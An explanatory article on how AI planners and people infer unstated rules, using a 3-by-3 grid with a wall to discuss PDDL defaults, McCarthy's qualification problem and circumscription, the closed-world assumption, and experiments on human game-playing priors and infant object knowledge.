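# Can AI planners infer rules they are not told? Unstated constraints such as impassable walls

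## What does a planner need to know, and what is an unstated rule?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a present situation to a desired one. A planner is any system that does this, such as a search program working through a formal description, a robot's controller, or a language model asked how to accomplish a task. Every planner starts from a description of the environment that includes some of the environment's rules and omits others. A stated rule is written in the instructions or the formal description, while an unstated rule holds in the environment but appears nowhere in what the planner receives. The standard example of an unstated rule is that walls block movement. Few people would think to write it down, but a planner that lacks it will route an agent through walls.

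### The parts of a planning problem

The textbook version of the task is the classical planning problem, which *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) defines by five things: a finite set of states, a starting state, a goal, a set of actions, and a transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. In the paper's delivery truck example, a state records where every package is (in a warehouse, on the truck, or delivered), the actions are load, unload and move, and the goal is where the packages should end up.

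Each action has preconditions, which must be true for it to succeed, and effects, which are the changes it makes. For example, loading a package requires the truck to be where the package is, and afterwards the package is on the truck. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if, beginning from the starting state, each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. A planner that is missing one precondition can therefore check every step and find no error in a plan that is invalid.

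*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) lists the simplifying assumptions of classical planning: nothing changes except through the planner's actions, every action has a predictable outcome, the whole state is visible, and states are discrete. Robots and simulated household agents can rarely see the whole state. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that must estimate the current state from the images and sentences they have received so far. A solution must still be possible under the environment's dynamics, even if no one has told the agent what those dynamics are.

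Planning programs usually read their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which a committee drew up for a 1998 planning competition. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in the original manual, *PDDL*, say the language is meant to express the "physics" of a domain. A PDDL description consists of a domain file, which holds the general rules, including each action's preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which holds the objects, starting state and goal of one case.

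PDDL has defaults for information an author leaves out. An action with no listed preconditions is always executable. A fact that the problem file does not list as true at the start counts as false. Anything an action's effects do not mention stays as it was. Omitting a rule therefore has the same effect as stating that it does not exist. The 1998 manual let authors switch off the assumption that unlisted facts are false. It also let them mark an action as usable only inside a larger prescribed procedure, an option meant for cases where nobody really knows all of the action's preconditions.

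A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model also takes in images. Either can plan directly by writing out the actions, or it can write the PDDL and leave the search to a planning program. Tantakoun and colleagues treat these as separate lines of research. An omitted rule is easier to find when the model writes PDDL, because a person can read the file and see that a line is missing.

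### A wall in a 3-by-3 grid

The example used throughout is a grid world, a simulated environment of square cells in which an agent acts step by step. At each step, the agent can move one cell up, down, left or right.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | agent starts here | wall | goal |
| **Row 2** | open | open | open |
| **Row 3** | open | open | open |

A person glances at this and goes around. To see what a planning program does, consider how the action of moving right might look in a domain file:

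```
(:action move-right
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (right-link ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))
```

The words with question marks stand for cells. The agent can move from one cell to another if it is in the first and the second is immediately to the right of the first. After the move, it is in the second cell and no longer in the first. *Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly this definition in a worked example shown to a vision-language model. That example also has a 3-by-3 grid, but the grid is empty, so the definition is complete. With a wall in row 1, column 2, the definition is incomplete because it doesn't mention walls, and the shortest plan that satisfies it is to move right twice.

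Adding the precondition `(not (wall ?to))` to each of the four move actions fixes the problem. The shortest plan then becomes down, right, right, up, which is the only four-move route. Without the precondition, two moves were enough.

### Rules and facts

A planner can also go wrong here even when it has the rule that walls block movement. Suppose the domain file contains the wall precondition, but the problem file doesn't list the wall at row 1, column 2. Unlisted facts count as false, so the planner treats the cell as open and again returns the plan "right, right". This time the wall's location is an unstated fact. In the earlier version, listing the wall in the problem file would have made no difference, because no action referred to walls.

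A missing fact and a missing rule can produce the same bad plan, but they need different remedies. A better look at the map supplies the fact but not, by itself, the rule, since a planner can have every wall marked on its map and still not know that walls restrict movement. The rule that walls block movement also carries over to every map of the game, while the fact that there is a wall in row 1, column 2 applies only to this one.

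The line between the two depends somewhat on how the author writes the description. The edge of the grid is also a barrier, but the move actions above need no rule about edges because no link leads off the board. An author could treat the wall the same way by deleting the links into row 1, column 2, and the planner would then take the detour without any wall rule. Hao and colleagues instead instruct their model to list every pair of adjacent cells, even where there are obstacles, so the preconditions have to block moves into obstacles. "Unstated rule" here means a regularity that holds across cases, regardless of where in the description a careful author might put it.

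### Rules that the environment enforces, and rules that it does not

In the Maze game that Hao and colleagues use, a move into a wall fails, so the game itself enforces the rule. Their FrozenLake game has ice holes instead of walls, and the agent can step into a hole, which ends the game. Their domain file models this indirectly. It allows a move onto a hole, but the preconditions rule out any move off it.

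Unlike a wall, a "do not enter" sign does not physically stop the agent. If a sign replaces the wall at row 1, column 2, the plan "right, right" reaches the goal but breaks the rule. Scoring planners only by whether they reach the goal would count this plan as a complete success.

PDDL could express such rules from the start. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish propositions that are always true, which no action can change, from safety constraints, which an agent could violate but must not. Their example is a software agent with orders not to delete files that have no backup on tape. But the 1998 definition tests safety constraints only at the end of the plan, so a plan may break one along the way if it is true again by the end. On the grid, a constraint of the form "the agent is not in row 1, column 2" would permit right, right, because the agent has left the forbidden cell when the plan ends.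 PDDL 3.0, the official language of the 2006 competition, added constraints on the whole course of a plan.

Violations can be harder to notice than entering a painted cell. *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark built on business software, focuses on such cases. In one example, an agent assigns an asset to a user and the system accepts the action, but an automatic background process then removes one of the user's clearances, and the agent sees no sign of a problem.

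### Four ways a rule can reach a planner

The plainest way to give a planner a rule is to state it. In the description of Maze they supply, Hao and colleagues state that hitting a wall makes the action fail, so anyone who reads English can learn the rule from it.

People mostly rely on prior knowledge to infer unstated rules. A prior is what a learner assumes about an environment before seeing any evidence from it, and most people assume that walls are solid before they enter a maze. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) makes the same point about everyday requests, in which speakers leave out constraints, such as privacy limits and accessibility needs, and expect listeners to infer them. A classical planning program has no such knowledge. It treats the word "wall" as an arbitrary symbol, so replacing it everywhere with "zone-7" would leave its plans unchanged. A language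 model has been trained on a great deal of text about walls, which is the main reason to hope that it might infer the missing rule, though the same replacement could remove much of that advantage.

Cues in the scene can also indicate rules. *ADAPT* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated households, includes objects whose usability changes without notice. For example, a microwave may already have something in it, and the agent has to work out from what it sees that the microwave must be empty before it can take the next dish. In the grid, a brick texture on row 1, column 2 would be a cue. Cues depend on prior knowledge, since bricks suggest an obstacle only to someone who already knows something about bricks.

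The last way to learn an unstated rule is by trial. Suppose the agent tries to move right and finds itself still in row 1, column 1. Walls may block movement, the command to move right may be broken, or the environment may ignore the first move of every game. Successfully moving right from an open cell in row 2 would rule out a broken command. The prompt printed in *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026) calls for this kind of work. When feedback is confusing, the model should consider which hidden rules would explain what happened and plan ways to check them, rather than assume that the environment is at fault. Trial depends on feedback, so it suits enforced rules much better than breakable ones. An agent can cross the "do not enter" cell a hundred times without getting any sign that it broke a rule.

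### Four ways to fail

A planner that gets the grid wrong may have failed in any of four ways.

| Failure | What it looks like in the grid |
|---|---|
| Not seeing | The planner takes row 1, column 2 for open floor and goes right, right. |
| Not inferring | The planner registers a wall there, has not worked out that walls block, and goes right, right. |
| Not using | The planner would say, if asked, that nobody can walk through a wall, and goes right, right anyway. |
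| Over-applying | Row 1, column 2 holds only a painted stripe that the agent may cross, and the planner goes down, right, right, up. |

Three of the four rows end in the same plan, so an observer cannot tell from the plan alone which failure occurred. Distinguishing the failures requires changing the test.

One way to test whether a planner fails because it misreads an image is to give it the same information as text. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) does this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goals. Each board comes both as a picture and as a grid of text symbols, with otherwise identical instructions, so the difference between a model's two scores shows how much reading the board from pixels hurts its performance. Misreading an image can also make a planner too cautious. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a FrozenLake board on which the cell below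 the start was ordinary ground. GPT-5 reported an ice hole there and predicted that stepping down would end the game, which applied the rule about holes correctly to a misread board.

Telling whether a planner failed to infer a rule or failed to use it requires evidence, separate from its plan, that it has the rule. One way to get that evidence is to ask the planner. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on examples of such games, then gave it a new rule under which stepping on an ice hole freezes the agent and cancels its next action. The model explained the rule correctly in 71.1% of cases but applied it correctly in none. Because the rule was stated, the gap between having it and using it is unusually clear. For unstated rules, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tests whether a model's internal activity indicates that a constraint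 applies and whether that information affects the answer.

Tests that all contain a wall cannot reveal over-applying, because a planner that always takes the detour out of general caution would score perfectly without understanding what walls do. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the usual way of testing language models on everyday questions. In their example, a person wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. "Drive" is correct because the car has to be there, but a model would also give that answer if it had merely learned that driving is the safe reply to questions of this type. They propose asking again with the constraint removed, for example by having the person buy a gift card instead, to see whether the answer changes.

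The grid version of that pair is the same board with and without the wall. A planner that has the rule and uses it goes around when the wall is there and straight across when it isn't. Going straight across both times is a missed constraint, meaning the planner ignores an unstated rule that applies. Going around both times is an over-applied constraint, meaning the planner obeys a rule that does not apply. A planner could also make both errors, going straight across when the wall is there and around when it isn't.

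Even a paired test needs a check on what the planner saw. *CapNav* (2026), which tests vision-language models on indoor navigation, includes error categories for models that report closed doors or clutter that do not exist, and for models that fail to notice that a doorway is too narrow for the agent. A model that avoids an imaginary closed door behaves just like one that treats every open door as forbidden. Describing the floor plan to both models in words should correct the first model's mistake but leave the second as cautious as before.

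## Why can a description never list every rule?

Adding one precondition repaired the grid, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that nobody could write down every rule in advance. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) considers the rule that if things get into a boat on one shore, the boat travels to another shore and the things get out, then they are on the other shore. The rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. An author can add those conditions, but a critic can always think of another problem, such as McCarthy's example of a passing hawk dropping a cow turd into a diesel boat's exhaust stack.

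The conditions for an action to succeed are too numerous to list, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. McCarthy also notes in *Circumscription* (1980) that a long list is hard to use. For example, a rowboat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. A planner that had to confirm every such condition would almost never set out, and someone could still name a condition it had missed.

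Grid worlds are a partial exception. Unlike the real corridor a robot moves through, a grid world runs on a program that contains all of its rules. Someone describing the game to a planner could in principle list every rule, but leaves some out through oversight or because they seem obvious.

### The bridge and the leak

McCarthy's main example is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If cannibals ever outnumber missionaries on either bank, they eat them. A computer program for solving the puzzle usually describes each situation with three digits, for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. It then searches for a sequence of crossings that leads from 331 to 000, and one solution takes eleven crossings.

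McCarthy was interested in the step from the English text to the three digits. Some of what the text omits is ordinary knowledge, such as that boats carry people and that rowing across a river does not change the number of missionaries. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, the section of the 1980 paper on the puzzle, McCarthy imagines a solver who, even after the puzzle's author adds these facts, suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If the author excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and after that a winged horse. When shown the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might have a leak.

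A sensible solver has to assume that there is no bridge and that the boat is sound. Assuming that nothing exists unless the text mentions it would rule out the bridge, but it would also rule out the oars, and then nobody could cross. McCarthy instead applies the assumption to obstacles. A boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and the solver assumes that nothing does unless the facts require otherwise.

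McCarthy argues that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges or sea monsters occur to them. At that point they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to, so they can't be dismissing a bridge as improbable.

### What an action leaves unchanged

The qualification problem is easy to confuse with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes named earlier, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). The frame problem concerns what stays the same after an action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. From rules that cover only what painting and moving change, it follows that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because there is no rule that moving preserves colour. Adding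 a sentence for every action and every property it doesn't affect would fix this, but M actions and N properties would need almost M × N sentences. The usual solution is a default, which is an assumption that holds unless there is evidence against it. In this case, the default is that properties stay the same.

PDDL assumes that an action changes only what its description lists, so the planner in the grid doesn't need a separate rule that moving right leaves the goal in place. The planner still plans a move into the wall, because this default doesn't cover whether the move is possible.

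McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, treats the frame problem and the qualification problem separately, using a small world of movable blocks. For the frame problem, the default is that a block stays where it is unless something moves it. For the qualification problem, the default is that a block someone tries to move reaches its destination unless it is too heavy or something is in the way. In 1977, McCarthy had suspected that a good solution to the qualification problem might also solve the frame problem, but had not worked out how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical version of the frame problem is now more or less solved.

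### Circumscription on the grid

Circumscription is McCarthy's method for turning "unless something prevents it" into logic. For the 3-by-3 grid, the description could contain three sentences:

1. A move to a neighbouring cell works unless the move is abnormal.
2. A move into a wall is abnormal.
3. There is a wall in row 1, column 2.

Ordinary logic can prove from these that moving right from the start is abnormal, but not that any other move is normal, since there might be a second wall or some other obstacle that nobody has mentioned. So it cannot prove that any plan works.

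Circumscription adds the conjecture that as few things as possible are abnormal. The planner first conjectures that the only wall is the listed one, and then that the only abnormal moves are those the facts force to be abnormal. McCarthy's 1980 formula for the second conjecture, with `ab` for "abnormal" and `m` for a move, is:

```
A(Φ) ∧ ∀m (Φ(m) → ab(m))  →  ∀m (ab(m) → Φ(m))
```

`A` stands for the facts about what makes moves abnormal, and `Φ` is any candidate description of the abnormal moves. `A(Φ)` is those facts with `Φ` in place of `ab`. The formula means that any candidate that fits the facts and covers only abnormal moves must cover all of them.

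Now let `Φ` be "a move into row 1, column 2". This choice fits the facts, and by sentence 2 every such move is abnormal, so these are the only abnormal moves. Of the 24 moves between neighbouring cells, three enter the wall. The planner may assume that the other 21 work, which is enough to show that the plan down, right, right, up works.

New information can undo this conclusion. If someone adds that row 2, column 2 is flooded and that moves into flooded cells are abnormal, the four-move plan no longer follows, and the shortest plan becomes down, down, right, right, up, up. In ordinary logic, whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added. Reasoning that lacks this property is called nonmonotonic, and McCarthy argued that common sense depends on such reasoning.

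The result depends on the defaults the author wrote. Without sentence 2, nothing forces any move to be abnormal, so under circumscription, every move works, including the one into the wall. An author could instead use the opposite default, that the agent can't enter a cell unless the description lists it as plain floor. That stops the agent at walls that the description doesn't mention, but also at a harmless painted stripe.

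| Defaults written in | Route when row 1, column 2 is a wall | Route when it has only a painted stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Moves work unless abnormal; nothing about walls | right, right (missed constraint) | right, right |
| Moves work unless abnormal; moves into walls are abnormal | down, right, right, up | right, right |
| The agent can enter only cells listed as plain floor | down, right, right, up | down, right, right, up (over-applied constraint) |

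Defaults can also conflict. Real walls have doorways, so a careful author might soften sentence 2 to say that a move into a wall is abnormal unless the wall is abnormal. The board can then be read in two ways, each of which assumes one abnormality. Either the move is abnormal, or the wall is an odd one that lets people through, and circumscription gives no basis for choosing between them. McCarthy met the same difficulty with rules about which birds fly. The remedy was to rank the defaults, which here means assuming first that walls are ordinary and only then that moves are. But the 1984 paper gave no general method for deciding the ranking.

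A better-known conflict is the Yale shooting problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one of the most troublesome obstacles to this kind of reasoning. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a turkey named Fred. A planner that only minimizes changes cannot conclude that Fred dies, because the facts fit equally well with the gun becoming unloaded during the wait.

### What silence means to different readers

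A description that never mentions walls leads a planning program and a person to different conclusions, because they interpret omissions differently.

A program that reads PDDL allows an action unless a precondition rules it out, which is why the first version of the grid let the agent through the wall. PDDL handles unlisted facts according to the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) named in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under this assumption, anything the database does not prove true is false. In Reiter's example, if an airline's database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, then that flight does not connect the two cities. The assumption also keeps databases shorter. Four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairings, and if four of them are real, the database lists those four and leaves out the other eight.

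Reiter warned that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline knows all of its own flights, but a robot rarely knows every obstacle in a building. With partial knowledge, the assumption can even produce a contradiction. Suppose a description states only that there is a wall in row 1, column 2 or in row 2, column 2. Neither wall can be proved, so the closed-world assumption treats both cells as open, which contradicts the description. Circumscription would conclude that exactly one of them is a wall.

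People interpret what a speaker leaves out by considering what the speaker would have bothered to say. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that conversation is normally cooperative and that speakers follow certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. If someone helping to mend a car hears that the job needs four screws, they should hand over four, not two or six.

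McCarthy uses an order for a bird cage to show how people interpret what a request omits. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though nobody said the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains about the cost of an unnecessary top, a judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned that the bird was a penguin. The builder is therefore expected to assume that the bird can fly unless told otherwise.

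Likewise, a person who gets directions through a maze with no mention of the walls assumes they are ordinary solid ones, because a speaker who knew that people could walk through one should have said so. The maxim also explains why a cooperative speaker would have to mention the bridge but not the rowboat's oars. The listener could not guess that the bridge was there, but would assume that the boat had oars.

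Stating every rule would not necessarily help a human reader. Grice was unsure whether saying too much breaks a rule of conversation, but he noted that it can mislead, because listeners may think the extra information has a special point. A player who reads that walls block movement might wonder which other solid-looking things can be walked through.

### Who chooses the defaults?

Circumscription worked on the grid because someone had written sentence 2. The main objection to defaults is that the author no longer has to list every condition but must still choose the right defaults. McCarthy accepted part of this objection. His 1980 paper says that a conclusion reached by circumscription is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

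As McCarthy also pointed out, a description's vocabulary affects which rule an agent learns from the same observation. Suppose the agent tries to move right from the start and stays where it is. If the description treats abnormality as a property of individual moves, the agent concludes that this one move is blocked, and it may next try to enter the cell on the right from below. If the description treats abnormality as a property of cells, the agent concludes that the cell is closed from every side.

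The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hubert Dreyfus's argument that deciding which facts are relevant leads to a regress. A program must identify its context to tell which facts are relevant, but it can identify the context only by picking out relevant features, which requires a broader context. One reply is that people also overlook things and manage anyway. Jerry Fodor answered that human fallibility doesn't explain how people decide what to ignore, which is what needs explaining.

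A more practical reply is that a learner can acquire the defaults from experience or from text, so nobody has to choose them by hand. McCarthy (2003) observed in *Elaboration Tolerance* that new facts are easy to add to a description in ordinary language when the reader has human background knowledge. A language model may have enough of that knowledge to handle such additions too. The car-wash question is a small test of whether it does, because the question leaves unstated that the car has to be there. One reason for doubt is that if writers follow Grice's maxim and omit what is obvious, it will also be missing from the text that models learn from.

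Learned priors can also supply conditions that do not hold. *ProRAC* (2025), which uses language models to work out how actions change a situation, links several of the models' errors to the frame and qualification problems. The models sometimes invented preconditions and then rejected actions that were possible. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Classical planners that had needed 50 to 55 seconds for one problem became fast when given a few preconditions proposed by a language model. But they had already found a seven-step plan without help, so the added preconditions saved time but did not supply a rule the planners needed.

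A default is still a guess, whether an author writes it or a model learns it. In a puzzle, convention makes the guess safe, but McCarthy points out that someone who met the six travellers at a real river would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. A program could act on such a hypothesis at once or first look for facts that might change the plan.

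## How do people work out rules nobody told them?

People rarely read the manual for an unfamiliar video game, but most soon learn to avoid the spikes and climb the ladders. They bring assumptions about what things are and how they behave, and they learn a lot from a few trials. An experimenter can measure how much each assumption helps by redrawing the game so that the assumption is no longer useful, while keeping the rules the same.

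### The same game with different pictures

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) begins with a small game in which a robot reaches a princess using brick platforms and ladders. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs, although nobody had told them the goal or which figure they controlled. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures instead of recognisable pictures, and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A program that learned by trial and error needed about four million inputs for either version. Changing the pictures hardly affected it because it had no expectations about ladders or princesses.

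The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink enemy. The researchers recruited 120 people for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each person played only one version. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but they did not know the goal. The researchers recorded how long each player took, how many times they died, and how many distinct game states they passed through, which is a measure of how much they wandered.

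| Version of the game | Minutes | Deaths | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks (hides their meaning) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space has textures like those of platforms and ladders (hides what is solid or climbable) | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
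| As in the 4.7-minute version, but no two platforms or ladders look alike (also hides similarity) | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks (also hides which things are objects) | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

Players used the meaning of objects to work out the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. But the blocks still stood out from the background, so players could treat each one as something worth visiting. Adding decoys removed that cue and raised the average time from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes.

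Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is the general idea that distinct objects are worth exploring. They rank similarity second, ahead of what objects mean and what they let a player do. The first ranking seems well supported, but the second is less certain because the version that hid similarity also hid what was solid or climbable. Hiding objects added 3.4 minutes to players' time, hiding similarity and hiding solidity added 2.9 minutes each, and hiding meaning added 2.5.

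Adding those four delays to the original 1.8 minutes gives a predicted time of about 13.5 minutes for the version that hid everything. Players took 20 minutes, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The gap is probably because people who lose only one cue partly make up for it with the others. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The redrawn games were also more cluttered, which might have slowed people down regardless of their assumptions. To check this, the researchers ran a learning program on smaller versions of the games. Hiding meaning, objects or solidity did not significantly affect the program. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of inputs it needed, probably because its neural network applied the same pattern detectors across the whole screen and so had a similarity assumption built in.

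### How one bump can cover every wall

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an object lets someone do. A platform affords standing and a ladder affords climbing. In a grid, an open cell affords entry but a wall does not. Affordances depend on the agent as well as the object. For example, a doorway that a child can pass through may be too narrow for a robot.

The 4.7-minute version of the platform game is the closest to the problem of the unstated wall. Players could see the key, the door and the spikes, but they could not see which areas were solid. They had to find out by trying to stand on things and climb them.

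Such trials are far more useful when objects look alike. Suppose a maze has 30 wall cells with the same grey brick pattern, and a player who knows nothing about walls tries to enter one and fails. If the player assumes that things that look alike behave alike, that one failure is a reason to avoid all 30. If every wall cell had a different pattern, the failure would be evidence about only that cell, and the player might need 30 failures to learn the same thing.

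The players' progress fits this account. When the game hid only what was solid or climbable, they started slowly and then sped up, as they would if they had learned which texture to stand on and which to climb. When no two platforms or ladders looked alike, they were still exploring slowly near the end.

The assumption can fail if a designer hides a passage behind one of the 30 grey cells. A player who has generalised from one bump will take a longer route or conclude there is no way out. Trying a few more walls would reveal the passage, but someone who is sure that walls block movement has little reason to try them.

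### Fifteen minutes of play

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compared people with the Double Deep Q-Network, then one of the leading game-learning algorithms, on four old Atari games. The algorithm used reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards it received. People outscored the fully trained algorithm in Frostbite and Venture but scored lower than it did in Amidar and Stargunner. The participants, 71 for Frostbite and 18 or 19 for each of the other games, had never played their game before. The researchers told them only which keys to use and that they should work out the rest.

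In all four games, people took only a few minutes to pass the scores the algorithm had reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In three of the games, they reached the level of a professional tester who had practised for two hours, and did so within their 15 minutes of play. In Frostbite and Venture, they also beat the score the algorithm had reached after 920 hours.

The comparison somewhat favors people, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge, because people start with a working visual system and the algorithm had to learn to see. It is also limited to the algorithms of 2017. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents with well-designed supporting software now get near-perfect scores on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions.

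To find out why people learned so fast, Tsividis and colleagues varied what new Frostbite players knew at the start. One group read the original manual, another watched a video of a good player for about a minute and a half, and a third played with the animals blurred into unrecognizable shapes.

| Group | Players | Average score in the first round of play |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 |
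| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 |
| Watched a good player | 72 | 1,144 |

Reading the manual or watching the video brought players to roughly the level that others reached after five minutes of play. Stating the rules therefore helped, though people could discover many of them quickly. The researchers suspect that players build a model of how the game works and use it to plan. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues later turned this idea into a learning program in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021).

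Blurring the animals in Frostbite made no significant difference, whereas hiding the meaning of objects in the platform game more than doubled the playing time. The blurred version of Frostbite left the water, ice floes and igloos clear, so players could still see where to stand. Knowing what an object is also helps only to the extent that the game follows convention. Frostbite's birds push the player around, which real birds are too light to do, so recognising them would not have helped much.

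### Do infants expect solid things to stop each other?

Both sets of experiments suggest that people depend heavily on very general assumptions about objects. Dubey and colleagues point out that these assumptions also seem to appear early. Infants treat objects as connected wholes by about two months, but can't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months.

The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that young infants do not understand that a hidden object still exists, because they do not search for one until about nine months. But searching requires coordinated actions, so Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman devised a test that required only looking, in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985).

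The experimenters showed 21 infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants' looking time had fallen by half. They then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose until it hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees, and came back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, then came back to reveal the box still standing. The experimenters created this illusion with two identical stages, only one of which held the box, and a one-way mirror that let them switch between the stages unnoticed.

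The infants had already grown bored with the full swing, so the researchers reasoned that infants who ignored the hidden box would look longer at the new, shorter swing. Instead, the infants looked longer at the full swing, which was impossible with the box in the way. A second group of 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it, and showed no overall preference. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds expect one solid object not to pass through another.

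Spelke and other researchers later tested infants as young as two and a half months and proposed that some knowledge of objects is innate or emerges very early, an idea called the core knowledge hypothesis. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, list its main principles: objects keep their boundaries as they move, they follow continuous paths, and no two of them occupy the same space at once. On this view, the rule that walls block movement is a special case of something people have known since infancy, which would explain why nobody thinks to write it down.

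Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, dispute the interpretation. Infants usually prefer new sights, but they can prefer a familiar one if they have not finished taking it in. The impossible event repeated the familiar movement, so a preference for familiarity could produce the same result without any knowledge of solidity. Their model of looking time makes the problem clear:

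```
Possible event:    L + C + B − P
Impossible event:  L − C + B + P
Impossible minus possible:  2P − 2C
```

`L` is the general level of looking, `C` is the effect of a change in the screen's movement since the first phase, `B` is the effect of the box having appeared, and `P` is the effect of surprise at something impossible. `C` is positive for infants who prefer novelty and negative for those who prefer familiarity. Infants look longer at the impossible event whenever `P` is greater than `C`. That could happen because `P` is large, or because `P` is zero and `C` is negative.

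To separate these explanations, Bogartz and colleagues showed 36 infants different events in the first phase and then showed all of them the same four test events. Looking times depended on how each test event related to what the infant had seen before, and impossibility had no effect of its own. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the first event fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement, as this account predicts. But the account does not easily explain the 1985 control group. Those infants had grown used to the same full swing but showed no overall preference for it, although those who saw it first looked at it longer in the first pair of trials.

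The dispute has since widened to all studies that treat longer looking as a sign of a violated expectation. Paulus (2022) argues that infant psychology should give up the method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as valid and reliable. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test, a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 1,899 infants. On average, infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at expected but visually new events than at familiar ones. More thorough familiarisation increased the second effect but not the first, which is hard to explain if both are simply reactions to new sights. The evidence that journals had favoured positive results was mixed.

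The meta-analysis supports the method better than it supports the claim about solidity, because it mixes studies of objects with studies of how people and other agents behave. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) measured infants' pupil dilation instead and found no difference between impossible events, including violations of solidity, and possible ones. With only 21 infants, though, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

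### Toddlers who do not use the wall

Even if infants know that solid things block each other, two-year-olds often fail to use that knowledge to find a ball. Hood and colleagues let children watch a ball fall behind a screen to the floor of a small stage three times. They then added a shelf, put one cup on it and another below it, and dropped the ball behind the screen again. The ball had to be in the upper cup, but only 12 of 30 two-year-olds looked there first. When other two-year-olds had to guess which cup held a ball, 25 of 30 chose the upper one, so the children who chose the lower cup in the main test had gone against the usual guess. Of the 15 children aged about two and a half, 14 chose correctly.

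In a harder version, a ball rolls down a ramp behind a screen with four doors until a wall across the ramp stops it. The wall is behind one of the doors, and its top is visible above the screen. *Object and event representation in toddlers* (Keen and Shutts, 2007) reviews studies of why children fail this task until about the age of three. In one study, children of two and a half and three looked longer when an opened door revealed the ball on the wrong side of the wall, but the two-and-a-half-year-olds still searched in the wrong places. Even two-year-olds looked longer when a puppet opened the correct door and the ball was missing, as though they had predicted where it would be.

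These children seem to have known the rule but not used it. Letting two-year-olds watch the ball stop against the wall before the screen came down hardly helped, even though they no longer had to infer where it would stop. Wrapping the wall in flashing red lights did not help much either. Keen and Shutts suggest that the children struggle to keep the ball, the wall and the door in mind together.

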